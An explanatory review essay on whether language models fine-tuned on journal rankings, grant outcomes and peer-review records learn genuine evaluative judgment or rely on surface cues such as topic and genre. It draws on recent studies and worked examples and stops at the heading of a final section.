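# Do models fine-tuned on institutional decisions learn to judge, or to recognise surface cues?

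## How a model is trained on an institution's decisions, and what it might learn

A fine-tuned judge is a language model trained further on an institution's past decisions so that it can give a verdict on a new case. The institution might be a journal that accepts and rejects manuscripts, a funding agency that ranks grant applications, or a company that selects job applicants. Records of these decisions can serve as example answers in areas where nobody can look up the right answer. For example, no proof-checker can determine whether a research idea deserves a year of someone's time, but editors have made decisions about such ideas for decades.

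A model that predicts an institution's decisions well may have learned what makes a case good by the institution's standard, or it may have learned only that papers on certain topics, or in a certain style, tend to be published in good journals. Much of the dispute over these models is about how to tell which of these a model has learned.

### Training on a one-word label

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It gets its general abilities from pre-training on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on inputs paired with the desired outputs. For a model trained to judge, the input is the case and the output is the verdict, often a single word.

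Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, applied this method to papers from eight fields. They used another language model to summarise each published article as a pitch of 120–150 words, which gives the research question and its framing but leaves out the results, the authors and the journal. They then labelled each pitch with one of four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair, limited) according to the journal that had published the article. Nobody rated the individual ideas to produce these labels. Each field supplied between roughly 2,100 and 5,600 training pairs, which is very little compared with the amount of data used in pre-training.

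For each pair, the model receives an instruction that describes the four tiers, followed by the pitch, and gives probabilities for what comes next. The training program looks up the probability on the recorded tier and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numerical settings, so as to raise it. Write $x_i$ for the instruction plus pitch, $y_i$ for the recorded tier and $\theta$ for the weights. Over $N$ pairs, training pushes down the loss

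$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

If a label takes up several tokens, their log-probabilities are added. A model that gives the correct tier a probability of 0.25, as random guessing would, has a loss of about 1.39 on that example. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Gong and colleagues masked the words of the pitch from the loss, so the model is trained to predict only the tier.

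To get a verdict on a new pitch, the program takes the probabilities of the four label words at the first position of the answer, discards everything else and rescales:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(k \mid x)}{\sum_{j} p_\theta(j \mid x)}, \qquad j \in \{\text{exceptional, strong, fair, limited}\}.$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 to the four words, and the remaining 0.20 to words that are not tiers. Dividing each of the four probabilities by their total, 0.80, gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.06. The verdict is "exceptional", and the judge's confidence in it is 0.50.

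The training loss depends only on the model's predictions, not on how it reaches them. If topic predicts the tier, the model can lower the loss by relying on topic, just as it can by relying on quality.

A model's verdict shows *evaluative judgment* when it depends on the properties that make a case good by the institution's standard, and changes when they change. A *surface cue* is a feature, such as topic, genre, wording or length, that correlates with the institution's recorded verdicts but isn't a reason for them. *Shortcut learning* is reliance on surface cues that work on data like the training data but fail when the correlation no longer holds.

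Whether a feature is a reason or a surface cue depends on the institution. A labour economics journal, for example, has good reason to reject an essay on medieval poetry because of its topic. So no fixed list of features can settle in advance what counts as a shortcut. The definition of judgment concerns only what the verdict depends on, and leaves open whether the institution's standard is good.

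### What goes into a recorded decision

A model can match the record by several routes because several things produce the record. A rough causal diagram looks like this:

- idea quality → reviewers' assessment → decision
- execution and writing → reviewers' assessment → decision
- author standing → reviewers' assessment → decision
- topic → which panel or journal handles the case → decision
- genre → which journal takes that kind of paper → decision
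- chance (who happens to review it) → decision

Topic and genre can also sway the reviewers directly. The causes are correlated with one another, since a fashionable topic may attract stronger researchers. A surface cue is usable only because of such correlations.

Execution and writing are the least controversial entry. Gong and colleagues point out that poor execution may leave a strong idea in a lower-tier journal, while good methods and prose may get a modest one into a top journal. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) analysed over 28,000 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found that clearer writing, balanced visuals and earlier submission were all correlated with acceptance. People with better ideas may also write more clearly and finish sooner, but a model trained on the outcomes can use clear writing to predict acceptance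 whether or not it causes acceptance.

Topic can predict funding even when reviewers have no preference about it. Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, studied 96,697 first-time grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Applications on the 15 topics most common among Black applicants got review scores similar to those of other applications, yet the agency funded 8.2% of them against 8.8% of the rest, mainly because these topics tended to go to institutes that fund a smaller share of the applications they receive. That gap is small, but award rates across institutes ranged from about 6% to 15%, so a model trained on these grants could predict funding somewhat better by using topic.

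Genre works in a similar way. *Academy of Management Review*, which is in the exceptional tier of the management data, publishes theory, not empirical studies. A pitch that proposes a theory and mentions no data therefore gives a hint about its tier, regardless of how good the theory is.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of author standing by sending reviewers one finance manuscript, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Reviewers saw the laureate's name, the colleague's name or no name. Of those who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the colleague's. Pitches carry no names, but standing still affects the labels, and other features of a text can substitute for a missing name. A hiring tool at Amazon, trained on past human decisions, still favoured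 men after applicants' names were removed, because the names of women's colleges also indicated gender.

Luck also affects these decisions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that two independent committees reviewing the same 882 submissions to the NeurIPS conference disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced about 35% disagreement. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. Still, their average scores correlated at 0.59, so their judgements clearly had something in common. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from public scores that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, and that paper quality accounts for 38–58% of the variance in scores, depending on the year.

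"Quality" in that estimate means whatever a paper's reviewers agree on. If they all favoured the same topics, that preference would count as quality too. A model can't learn chance from the text, so chance limits its accuracy and makes a middling score hard to interpret. A model that is right 60% of the time may have missed most of what it could have learned, or it may be close to the limit.

### Two judges with the same score

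In an invented example, a journal receives papers on remote work and on payroll accounting, and it accepts every strong paper and rejects every weak one. Most of the strong papers happen to be about remote work. In a test set of 200 papers that neither judge saw in training, 100 are strong (80 on remote work, 20 on payroll) and 100 are weak (20 on remote work, 80 on payroll).

One judge assesses quality from short pitches, so it misjudges one paper in five, equally often on both topics, and gets 160 of 200 right. The other judge uses only the topic. It accepts everything on remote work and rejects everything on payroll, and it also gets 160 right, 80 strong papers and 80 weak ones, so both judges are 80% accurate. If the journal reversed one decision in ten at random, their expected scores would still be equal, at 148 each.

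A new set could have 50 papers in each of the four combinations of topic and quality, so that the two are unrelated. The judge that reads quality would still get 160 of the 200 right, while the judge that reads topic would get 100, about what guessing would get.

Real training would probably produce something in between. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work out what a classifier does if it fits its training data perfectly while a shortcut is available. With a yes-or-no label, its log-odds split into two parts:

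$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept}\mid x)}{P(\text{reject}\mid x)} = c(x) + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{accept})}{P(s \mid \text{reject})}.$$

Here $c(x)$ is the evidence about the label from the content, and $\lambda(s)$ is a fixed bonus or penalty for the cue $s$. At the invented journal, a pitch on remote work gets a bonus of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, and a pitch on payroll gets an equal penalty. A pitch that reads as strong also gets 1.39 for its content, because that reading is right four times in five. A strong-looking pitch therefore has a 94% chance of acceptance if it is on remote work and a 50% chance if it is on payroll.

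This mixed judge tosses a coin when the evidence balances, and is again expected to be right on 160 ordinary papers. But its average loss is lower, about 0.37 against 0.50 for either pure judge, so training pushes the model towards it.

| Judge | Correct of 200 ordinary papers | Correct of 200 with topic and quality separated |
|---|---|---|
| Reads quality | 160 | 160 |
| Reads topic | 160 | 100 |
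| Weighs both | 160 | 130 |

The formula assumes that topic and relevant content are unrelated among accepted papers, and also among rejected ones. This holds for the invented journal because it was set up that way. It fails wherever editors accept weak papers because of their topic, and the two parts then no longer separate so neatly.

Even so, accuracy on held-out cases that resemble the training cases cannot show which rule a judge follows, because any rule that relies on a correlation keeps its score as long as the correlation holds. An analyst who suspected that a judge was relying on topic could check the 40 ordinary papers that go against the trend, where the quality-reading judge gets 32 right and the topic-reading judge gets none. But this check works only if the analyst suspects the right cue and there are enough exceptions to give a meaningful result.

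In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test items, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that assumes a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other one gets these pairs wrong. Accuracy on them ranged from 0% to 66%.

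### Where the idea of shortcut learning comes from

The term goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), whose *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* brought together failures previously described under separate names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. They define a shortcut by its behaviour, as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, a small network is trained to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always sit in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns the corners, and performs at chance once the positions change. Rules based on shape, size or position would all fit the training images, and nothing in those images marks shape as the rule the researchers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues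 suggest that networks often learn such cues because the usual loss puts little pressure on them to learn anything else once they have found a simple predictor.

Later work attributed some of the problem to the training procedure rather than the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed, with examples from medical imaging to language, that the same procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) introduced a measure of how far a dataset allows models that fit it equally well to disagree on other data.

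*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) argued that fine-tuning model judges on a single task had turned them into narrow classifiers, overfitted to their training data. A classifier roughly 20 times smaller did about as well. However, those judges graded chatbot answers and were not trained on an institution's decisions.

The most recent studies look at fine-tuning itself. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats a fine-tuning dataset as confounded, because it reflects accidents of how it was collected as well as the task. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, removed the weaker components of fine-tuning's weight changes. On one dataset, this cut a measure of shortcut reliance by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. If that result holds more widely,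 a model may learn both the task and the shortcut, in partly separable form, and asking which of the two it has learned would be too simple.

Researchers have several ways to test whether a model judges quality or recognises surface cues. Input compression gives the model a much shorter version of a case than it had in training, to see whether its verdict stays the same without the original wording and detail. Calibration tests compare the model's confidence with how often it is right. Transfer tests apply the model to other years, fields or populations, where the correlations in its training data may have changed. Controlled edits alter one property of a text, such as its topic, and hold the rest fixed. Internal probes search the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, for a representation of quality distinct from topic and style.

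## The case that these models learn real judgment

Gong and colleagues claim most explicitly that a fine-tuned model can learn judgment. The first version of their study, *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (March 2026), covered management, with a check in economics. They use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which untested ideas are worth pursuing, and they described it as "deposited in the institutional record, waiting to be extracted". In May they extended the study to eight social sciences and changed the title, but kept the central claim.

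Proponents argue that a field's publication record reflects thousands of decisions by people who knew the field. They add that a model trained only on pitches and their tiers can sort new pitches into tiers better than editors can, and that it behaves in other ways as a competent judge would. They conclude that the model has learned the standard behind the decisions, not just surface patterns in the text.

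### Eight fields and four tiers

The labels depend on a journal ranking that people made before any model saw a pitch. In management, researchers with expertise in the field sorted 19 journals into the four tiers themselves and asked colleagues about borderline cases. In the other seven fields, specialists nominated journals for each tier. The researchers then compared the nominations with citation figures, published journal rankings and the flagship journals of professional associations, and settled disagreements through further consultation.

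Qwen3-235B, which wrote the pitches, was instructed to keep the authors' own terms and degree of certainty, and not to improve a weakly framed idea. One published example comes from a paper on whether listing video-gaming skills on a résumé helps job applicants. The pitch mentions possible stereotypes about gamers, the lack of evidence on résumé screening, an experiment that compares gaming with volleyball, and the theory behind it. The results weren't removed perfectly, because the last sentence hints at what the study found by referring to a gap between the benefits of such skills and "actual hiring biases".

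Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano separately for each field. They tested each model on pitches that were not in its training data, using 120 in management and 200 in every other field. The pitches were split equally among four tiers, so random guessing would get 25% right.

| Field | Training pairs | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-4.1-nano |
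|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 76.0% | 85.5% | 81.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 64.0% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 61.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 51.0% | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2% | 58.3% | 57.5% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 50.5% | 58.5% | 54.0% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 53.5% | 53.5% | 55.5% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 53.5% |

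All 24 models got more than half of their pitches right. Each also beat the same model before fine-tuning, which mostly scored close to 25% on the same pitches with the same instructions. The gains ranged from 25 to 54 percentage points and averaged 35. Since the two versions differ only in the fine-tuning, the gain must come from the institutional record. This comparison is the strongest part of the case, but it shows only that the models learned something from the record, which could be a preference for certain topics.

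Training all 24 models cost about $80 in fees and took 72 hours of computing on A100 chips. Gong and colleagues take the large gain from so little data and money as a sign that the record is an efficient source of training. It might also mean that the models learned something simple.

The amount of data doesn't explain the differences between fields. Psychology had about half as many training pairs as business and finance, yet its best model scored 30 points higher. Gong and colleagues suggest that fields with more standardised publishing conventions and sharper boundaries between tiers have less noise in their labels, so even a perfect judge of ideas could score higher there. They have no independent measure of standardisation, so this is conjecture.

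### Editors on the same pitches

For management, the researchers also recruited a panel of 48 editors and editorial board members of leading management journals, who rated eight pitches each on average. Individually, the experts matched the journal's tier 36.2% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches, compared with 59.2% for the best fine-tuned model. A second panel of 174 doctoral students, postdocs and early-career faculty did about as well by majority vote, at 40.8%.

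The experts' 41.6% covers only 89 of the 120 pitches, because their votes tied on the other 31. The ties don't explain the gap between the experts and the models. On the same 89 pitches, two fine-tuned models with their probabilities averaged got 56 right (62.9%), while the expert majority got 37. The pair got 17 of the 31 tied pitches right, a slightly lower rate, so leaving those pitches out probably raised both scores a little.

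Panel size also affects the score. Each pitch received about three expert ratings but about 21 junior ones. When the researchers drew smaller junior panels to match the expert panels, the juniors' majority vote fell to 36.1%. More ratings might have raised the experts' score too, but the juniors gained about five points from seven times as many ratings, which suggests that the experts still wouldn't have closed the gap.

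A bigger difficulty is that the survey asked the experts how good each idea was, but the researchers counted a rating as correct only when it matched the journal's tier. An editor who rates a top journal's idea as weak is therefore marked wrong, even if the idea is weak. The models had been trained on 4,479 examples of where the tier boundaries lie. The experts' exact ratings agreed hardly more than chance would produce (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.047, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but a measure that gives credit for near misses was higher, at 0.307. So the experts had some shared sense of which ideas were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. Part of the models' lead must come from having learned where to draw those lines.

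The pair of models and the expert majority were both right on 24 of the 89 pitches, close to the $56 \times 37 / 89 \approx 23$ expected if their successes were unrelated. This fits the view that the record holds knowledge that no small group of editors can supply, but it would also fit a model that uses cues editors ignore. It does count against the view that the model is a more consistent version of the panel.

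### Models that had only instructions

Gong and colleagues also gave the management pitches to eleven frontier reasoning models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. These models received written criteria for novelty and usefulness but no fine-tuning. They averaged 31.1%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 38.8%. Six of the eleven never rated a pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. Leniency explains only part of the shortfall, because a judge that never used the lowest tier could still get 75% right.

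The runs date from March 2026, with GPT-5.5 added in May, and newer models have appeared since. Gong and colleagues expect general progress to help only slowly because they think the prompted models lack exposure to the field's decisions, not reasoning ability. Across the eight fields, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning averaged 32.4%, about four points more than GPT-5.2.

Later work on related tasks gives this view some support. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. In *PaperCritic* (2026), a small model trained to assess the soundness of papers beat Claude Opus 5 by 6.0 points on F1, a score that combines the share of a reviewer's points that are right with the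 share of the right points it finds.

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), which looked at finance and accounting papers, GPT-5's correctness scores predicted whether a paper would be published, but its scores for originality and significance did not. A pitch without results gives a model little to check for correctness, which may be one reason prompted models do so badly on pitches. None of these studies used the pitches of Gong and colleagues, so the 28-point gap in management applies to the models of spring 2026 and could be smaller now.

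### How a noisy record could teach a consistent standard

Gong and colleagues use the idea of tacit knowledge to explain how editors' decisions could teach a model anything when editors barely agree with one another. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that people know more than they can put into words. A person can recognise a face, for example, without being able to explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins later described a collective kind of tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community and which people acquire by taking part in its life. On this account, no single reviewer can state the field's standard or apply it reliably, but the standard shows up in the field's decisions taken together. The economist David Autor had predicted that machine learning would get around Polanyi's problem by learning from outcomes instead of explicit rules.

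The statistical part of the argument is easy to make precise. Suppose that the field's shared standard assigns each pitch $x$ a tier $t(x)$, but that in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases chance takes over and picks one of the four tiers at random. The probability of finding tier $k$ in the record is then

$$P(y = k \mid x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[k = t(x)] + \frac{\varepsilon}{4},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k = t(x)]$ equals 1 for the tier that the standard assigns and 0 for the others. If chance decides 60% of the cases, the right tier has a probability of $0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55$ and each wrong tier has 0.15. A model that keeps lowering its training loss moves towards these probabilities, provided that it has enough data. Its top choice would then be the right tier every time, although the record itself is right only 55% of the time. A student can thus become more reliable than its teachers,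 because it averages over mistakes that they don't share.

Even so, a model that always named the right tier would agree with this record only 55% of the time. The best model in public administration scored exactly 55%, but nobody knows how large $\varepsilon$ is in that field.

Averaging can't remove a preference that most reviewers share, because that preference is part of $t(x)$. Averaging noisy decisions could produce a consistent standard, but that standard may not concern the quality of ideas.

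Authors' standing is one such influence that the record might contain. To test for it, Li, one of the three researchers, applied the economics judge to pitches from 6,208 working papers circulated between 2010 and 2015 in *Merit or networks?* (2026). Of the papers scoring in the top 1%, 57.1% were later published in one of the five leading journals, compared with 5.8% of the bottom half. The scores correlated at only 0.06 with an index of the authors' professional connections.

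That is good evidence that the judge doesn't simply infer which authors are well connected. The figure slightly understates the relation, since papers by authors with at least some connections scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than those by authors with none. Li describes the score as a prediction of quality from the text, not a measure of intrinsic merit. Li nonetheless uses the judge as a measure in *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which compares AI-generated research ideas with human ones.

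### Different models, similar verdicts

If several models with different designs learn the same thing from a record, what they learned probably reflects the record rather than a quirk of one model. The three models that Gong and colleagues trained in every field come from two companies and differ in size and internal design. All three did best in psychology, second best in economics and third best in communication.

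In management, where the researchers also fine-tuned the larger GPT-4.1, any two of the four models gave the same verdict on 63% to 71% of the pitches. Their agreement beyond chance averaged a kappa of 0.55, roughly ten times the experts' figure, though the two versions of kappa aren't strictly comparable. All four models agreed on 51 of the 120 pitches and were right on 36 of them. They agreed on 14 of the 30 pitches from exceptional journals and were right on all 14. They also agreed on 12 pitches from strong journals, but were right on only 6.

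This convergence rules out the worry that each model had learned something arbitrary of its own. But the four models learned from the same pitches with the same labels, so a surface cue in those data would be available to all of them. The 15 unanimous mistakes show that they do share errors. Equal scores are even weaker evidence of a shared rule, as the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT showed. Gong and colleagues treat the agreement figures as descriptive and use accuracy to assess correctness.

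### Why written reasoning did worse

If the standard is tacit, a model that must reason in words before reaching a verdict should do worse than one that learns directly from examples. Gong and colleagues tested this in management with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

For each pitch, the model wrote several chains of reasoning, each of which ended in a tier. An answer earned 1 point for the exact tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and nothing otherwise. It also earned nothing if the reasoning pointed to a different tier from the final answer. Training then compared every answer with the others for the same pitch. If answer $i$ earned reward $R_i$, and the group had mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage was

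$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage became more likely and the others less likely.

The resulting model scored 40.3%, better than the average frontier model but well below the 55.0% to 59.2% of the four models that learned the labels directly. Extended reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5 either. It scored 31.2% with high reasoning and 32.3% without, over all 1,520 pitches from the eight fields. Gong and colleagues connect these results with psychological research in which people made worse holistic judgments after putting their reasons into words.

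In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) found the same pattern with different data. They trained models on decisions to accept or reject machine-learning papers, after removing authors' identities and formatting clues. The test papers were submissions to the ICLR conference, half accepted and half rejected, so guessing would get 50% right. Direct fine-tuning reached 68.3% when the model saw page images and 66.0% when it saw only text. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached 55.0% and 56.1%, respectively.

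However, the more mundane explanation is that a single noisy accept-or-reject decision is a poor reward for learning long chains of reasoning. When all the answers for a pitch earn the same reward, every advantage $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that pitch, whereas direct fine-tuning gives it the right label every time. The text-only model in *PaperScorer* accepted 93% of the papers, which looks more like failed training than like good judgment made worse by putting it into words. So the result is robust for these training methods, but it gives only weak support to the idea that the knowledge is tacit.

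Another finding from Konan and colleagues supports the case. Their model was never given reviewers' ratings, yet its predicted probability of acceptance for ICLR papers had a correlation of 0.48 with the average rating, higher than for any of the prompted models. It had learned a graded scale from yes-or-no labels. Ratings largely determine the decisions, so any cue that predicts one will tend to predict the other, but a model that had learned only a crude rule would be unlikely to track the ratings this well. The advantage over prompted models was much smaller here than in management. The best prompted model reached 65.6% on ICLR papers, less than three points behind.

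### Three signs of judgment

Besides accuracy, Gong and colleagues point to three properties of their models that, they argue, surface pattern matching would not produce.

The first piece of evidence for real judgment is that the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 kept most of its accuracy when the researchers replaced the management pitches with statements of 40–60 words, which left out much of the theory, method and claimed contribution. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano did not. GPT-4.1 also did better than its untrained version and the frontier models in a test that asked it to choose the better of two pitches, although it had been trained only to label one pitch at a time. Finally, each of the 24 models in the main study was on average more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. The researchers compare this to a skilled reviewer who knows when a verdict is firm and when it is a guess. The human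 experts' confidence ratings did not reliably reflect this distinction.

### Editorial dialogues at *Nature Communications*

The claim extends beyond the social sciences and journal rankings. In *FirstPass*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the correspondence between reviewers and authors at *Nature Communications*, which has routinely published its review files since November 2022. They collected 3,668 exchanges about papers in biology, chemistry, neuroscience, physics and earth science, and labelled each by its number of review rounds, with "standard" for two and "extended" for three or more.

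Singh and colleagues argue that scientific judgment is visible in how the dialogue between reviewers and authors develops. A reviewer who asks for a control experiment and accepts the new data has changed their view of the paper, while one who repeats the same objection has found a problem that the authors couldn't fix. A model that can tell these cases apart could identify which criticisms matter. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to read a paper with its reviews and replies, often around 10,000 tokens, and answer with one of the two labels.

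The model was right on 80.5% of 318 test cases, compared with 65.4% for always answering "standard" and about 70% for a prompted Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its accuracy was between 76.9% and 83.8% in all five sciences, which the researchers take as a sign that it responds to unresolved concerns rather than to a discipline's vocabulary. They also found that training depended on masking the input from the loss, as Gong and colleagues had done. Without masking, the thousands of words in the input outweighed the one-word label, and accuracy dropped to 62.0%.

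This is much weaker evidence of learned judgment than the study of journal tiers, because the untrained Qwen model did almost as well. In 57 cases only one of the two models was correct, the fine-tuned model in 34 and the untrained one in 23. That puts the untrained model's accuracy at about 77%, and the difference is not statistically significant. *FIRSTPASS* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the dataset, proposes that a model shows alignment with expert editorial judgment if it reaches 75% on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The fine-tuned model scored 78.2%, but the untrained one scored 73.3%, just short of the threshold, without any training on the journal's decisions.

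The input is also a problem, because the model reads what the reviewers wrote and can use their judgment without having any of its own. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it may rely on phrases such as "major revision required", and that extra rounds can result from a reviewer's style or from logistics. They describe the input as the full dialogue, and if that includes a third round of reports, the model could find the answer by counting the rounds. Every paper in the data was eventually published, so the model never had to tell an acceptable paper from an unacceptable one. Singh and colleagues suggest comparing a model that sees only the manuscript with one that sees the whole dialogue, which would show how much of the 80.5% comes from the science and how much from the reviewers' words.

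## The case that they learn surface cues, or only the institution's habits

There are two objections to the claim that fine-tuned models learn to judge. The first is that they recognise topics, genres and phrasings that tend to appear in good journals, and that their accuracy would collapse if these features stopped correlating with quality. The second is that judgment and cues are not clear alternatives, because editors may themselves favour certain topics or a polished style. A model that copies such editors reproduces the institution's decisions, but its scores may still be a poor guide to which ideas are good.

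### A tier is a fact about a journal

In the study by Gong and colleagues, each pitch takes its tier from a fixed list of journals. Anyone who could work out which journal published the paper would therefore score 100%, without forming any opinion of the idea. Write $J_k$ for the set of journals in tier $k$, and $P(j \mid x)$ for the probability that journal $j$ published the paper behind pitch $x$. The best prediction that a model can make is then

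$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{j \in J_k} P(j \mid x).$$

Training pushes the model towards this sum, whatever information the model uses to estimate it. The quality of the idea is useful information, because better ideas are more likely to appear in better journals. Topic is useful too, and may be far more useful for a specialised journal. For example, the limited tier in economics includes *ASTIN Bulletin*, a journal of actuarial science. If nine in ten training pitches on insurance pricing came from that journal, a new pitch on the subject would start with at least a 90% probability of "limited", however good it was.

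The tiers are also an imperfect record of editors' decisions, because authors choose where to submit. An actuary who publishes in *ASTIN Bulletin* may never have sent the paper to *Econometrica*, so the label "limited" may reflect the author's choice of audience as much as anyone's judgment of the idea.

Gong and colleagues saw prompted models guess the journal in this way. When one of their management prompts described the tiers by reference to well-known journal rankings, frontier models routinely listed journals in their reasoning and then matched the pitch to a group of journals by style and topic, without evaluating the idea. The researchers called this leakage and left the prompt out of their main comparison. Fine-tuning rewards much the same shortcut, since the labels come from journals, and a fine-tuned judge answers with a single word, so there is no written reasoning to reveal the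 habit.

However, the frontier models remained well behind the fine-tuned ones even with the prompt that named journal rankings, so general knowledge of what each journal publishes is evidently not enough. If the fine-tuned models work by recognising journals, they must have learned finer associations from their thousands of training pairs, which is possible.

### What the journal lists give away

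How much topic and genre could help a model depends on which journals are in each tier. In management, the exceptional tier includes *Strategic Management Journal*, *Organization Science* and *Administrative Science Quarterly*, which publish on business strategy and the theory of organisations, and *Academy of Management Review*, which publishes only theory. Four of the limited tier's five journals appear in the test set, and all four deal with the psychology of people at work, so a pitch about corporate strategy is very unlikely to be "limited".

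The reverse doesn't hold, because *Journal of Applied Psychology* is in the exceptional tier and *Personnel Psychology* is in the strong one. A model that relied on topic should find exceptional pitches easier to recognise than limited ones. The best management model fits this pattern, recognising 24 of the 30 exceptional pitches but only 14 of the 30 limited ones, although a model that judged quality leniently would produce the same result.

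In psychology, genre is the more obvious cue. Three of the four exceptional journals publish mainly reviews or theory: *Psychological Bulletin*, *Annual Review of Psychology* and *Psychological Review*. Only *Psychological Science* publishes mostly new studies. Most of the 13 limited journals publish ordinary empirical work, often on a narrow subject such as religion or infancy. So a pitch that proposes to synthesise a literature probably comes from one of the upper tiers. Treating such a pitch as an untested idea is also odd, since a review covers existing research.

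Psychology is also the field in which the models did best. Gong and colleagues credit its standardised conventions, such as structured abstracts and explicit hypotheses. They attribute the low score in public administration partly to several of its top journals overlapping in subject with neighbouring fields. One would also expect both results if the models relied on genre and topic.

Genre can't be the whole explanation, though. *Nature Reviews Psychology* is in the strong tier, and *Aggression and Violent Behavior*, which publishes many reviews, is in the fair tier. A model that only recognised reviews would have trouble telling pitches from these journals apart from exceptional ones, but the best psychology model correctly classified 44 of the 50 exceptional pitches and 45 of the 50 strong ones.

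The most telling evidence comes from economics. Its exceptional tier consists of the five leading general-interest journals, and its strong tier consists largely of major journals that cover the same subjects. The lower tiers contain specialist journals, including ones on economic history, health economics and population economics in the fair tier, and on agriculture, culture and post-Soviet affairs in the limited tier. Gong and colleagues report precision (the share of a model's verdicts for a tier that were right) and recall (the share of a tier's pitches that it found). Together, these figures show how their best economics model distributed its verdicts.

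| Tier | Pitches in the test set | Pitches the model put there | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 50 | 36 | 23 |
| Strong | 50 | 82 | 39 |
| Fair | 50 | 38 | 37 |
| Limited | 50 | 44 | 40 |

The model hardly ever confused the two lower tiers. It misjudged ten of the limited pitches, but only one of its "fair" verdicts was wrong, so it must have rated at least nine of those ten "strong" or "exceptional". A model that was judging quality should usually place an overestimated pitch one tier too high. This model nearly always skipped a tier, which is easier to explain if it was sorting by subject. *Quantitative Economics* is in the limited tier, although it comes from the same learned society as *Econometrica* and covers similar material, so its pitches could account for some of these errors.

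Where the subjects overlap, the model did much worse. It put at least 95 of the 100 exceptional and strong pitches in one of those two tiers, but chose the right one for only 62. Choosing between the two at random would have got just under 50 right. So the model could distinguish the very best journals from the next best to some extent, and topic is a less plausible explanation for that. But with the same results on the lower tiers and random choices between the top two, the overall score would still have been about 63%, compared with the actual 69.5%. Recognising subjects could therefore account for most of the score in economics, though some of the success on the lower tiers may come from judging quality.

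Business and finance shows a similar pattern. At least six of the 14 journals in the limited tier specialise in accounting or auditing, and the best model correctly identified 33 of the 50 limited pitches. The fair tier includes *Journal of Empirical Finance* and *Journal of Financial Markets*, which cover subjects close to those of the top finance journals. The model correctly identified only 13 of the 50 fair pitches, about as many as it would have by guessing.

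Part of the trouble is that "limited" has two meanings. The models' instructions describe a limited idea as a weak contribution, but the supplement describes the journals in that tier as "narrower-impact, regional, specialized, newer, or field-mismatch outlets", which has more to do with subject and audience than with weakness. The sociology list includes two tourism journals, for instance, and the public administration list includes *Climate Policy*. Gong and colleagues flagged such journals, and those that mostly publish reviews, for separate sensitivity checks but don't report the results.

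### The missing baseline

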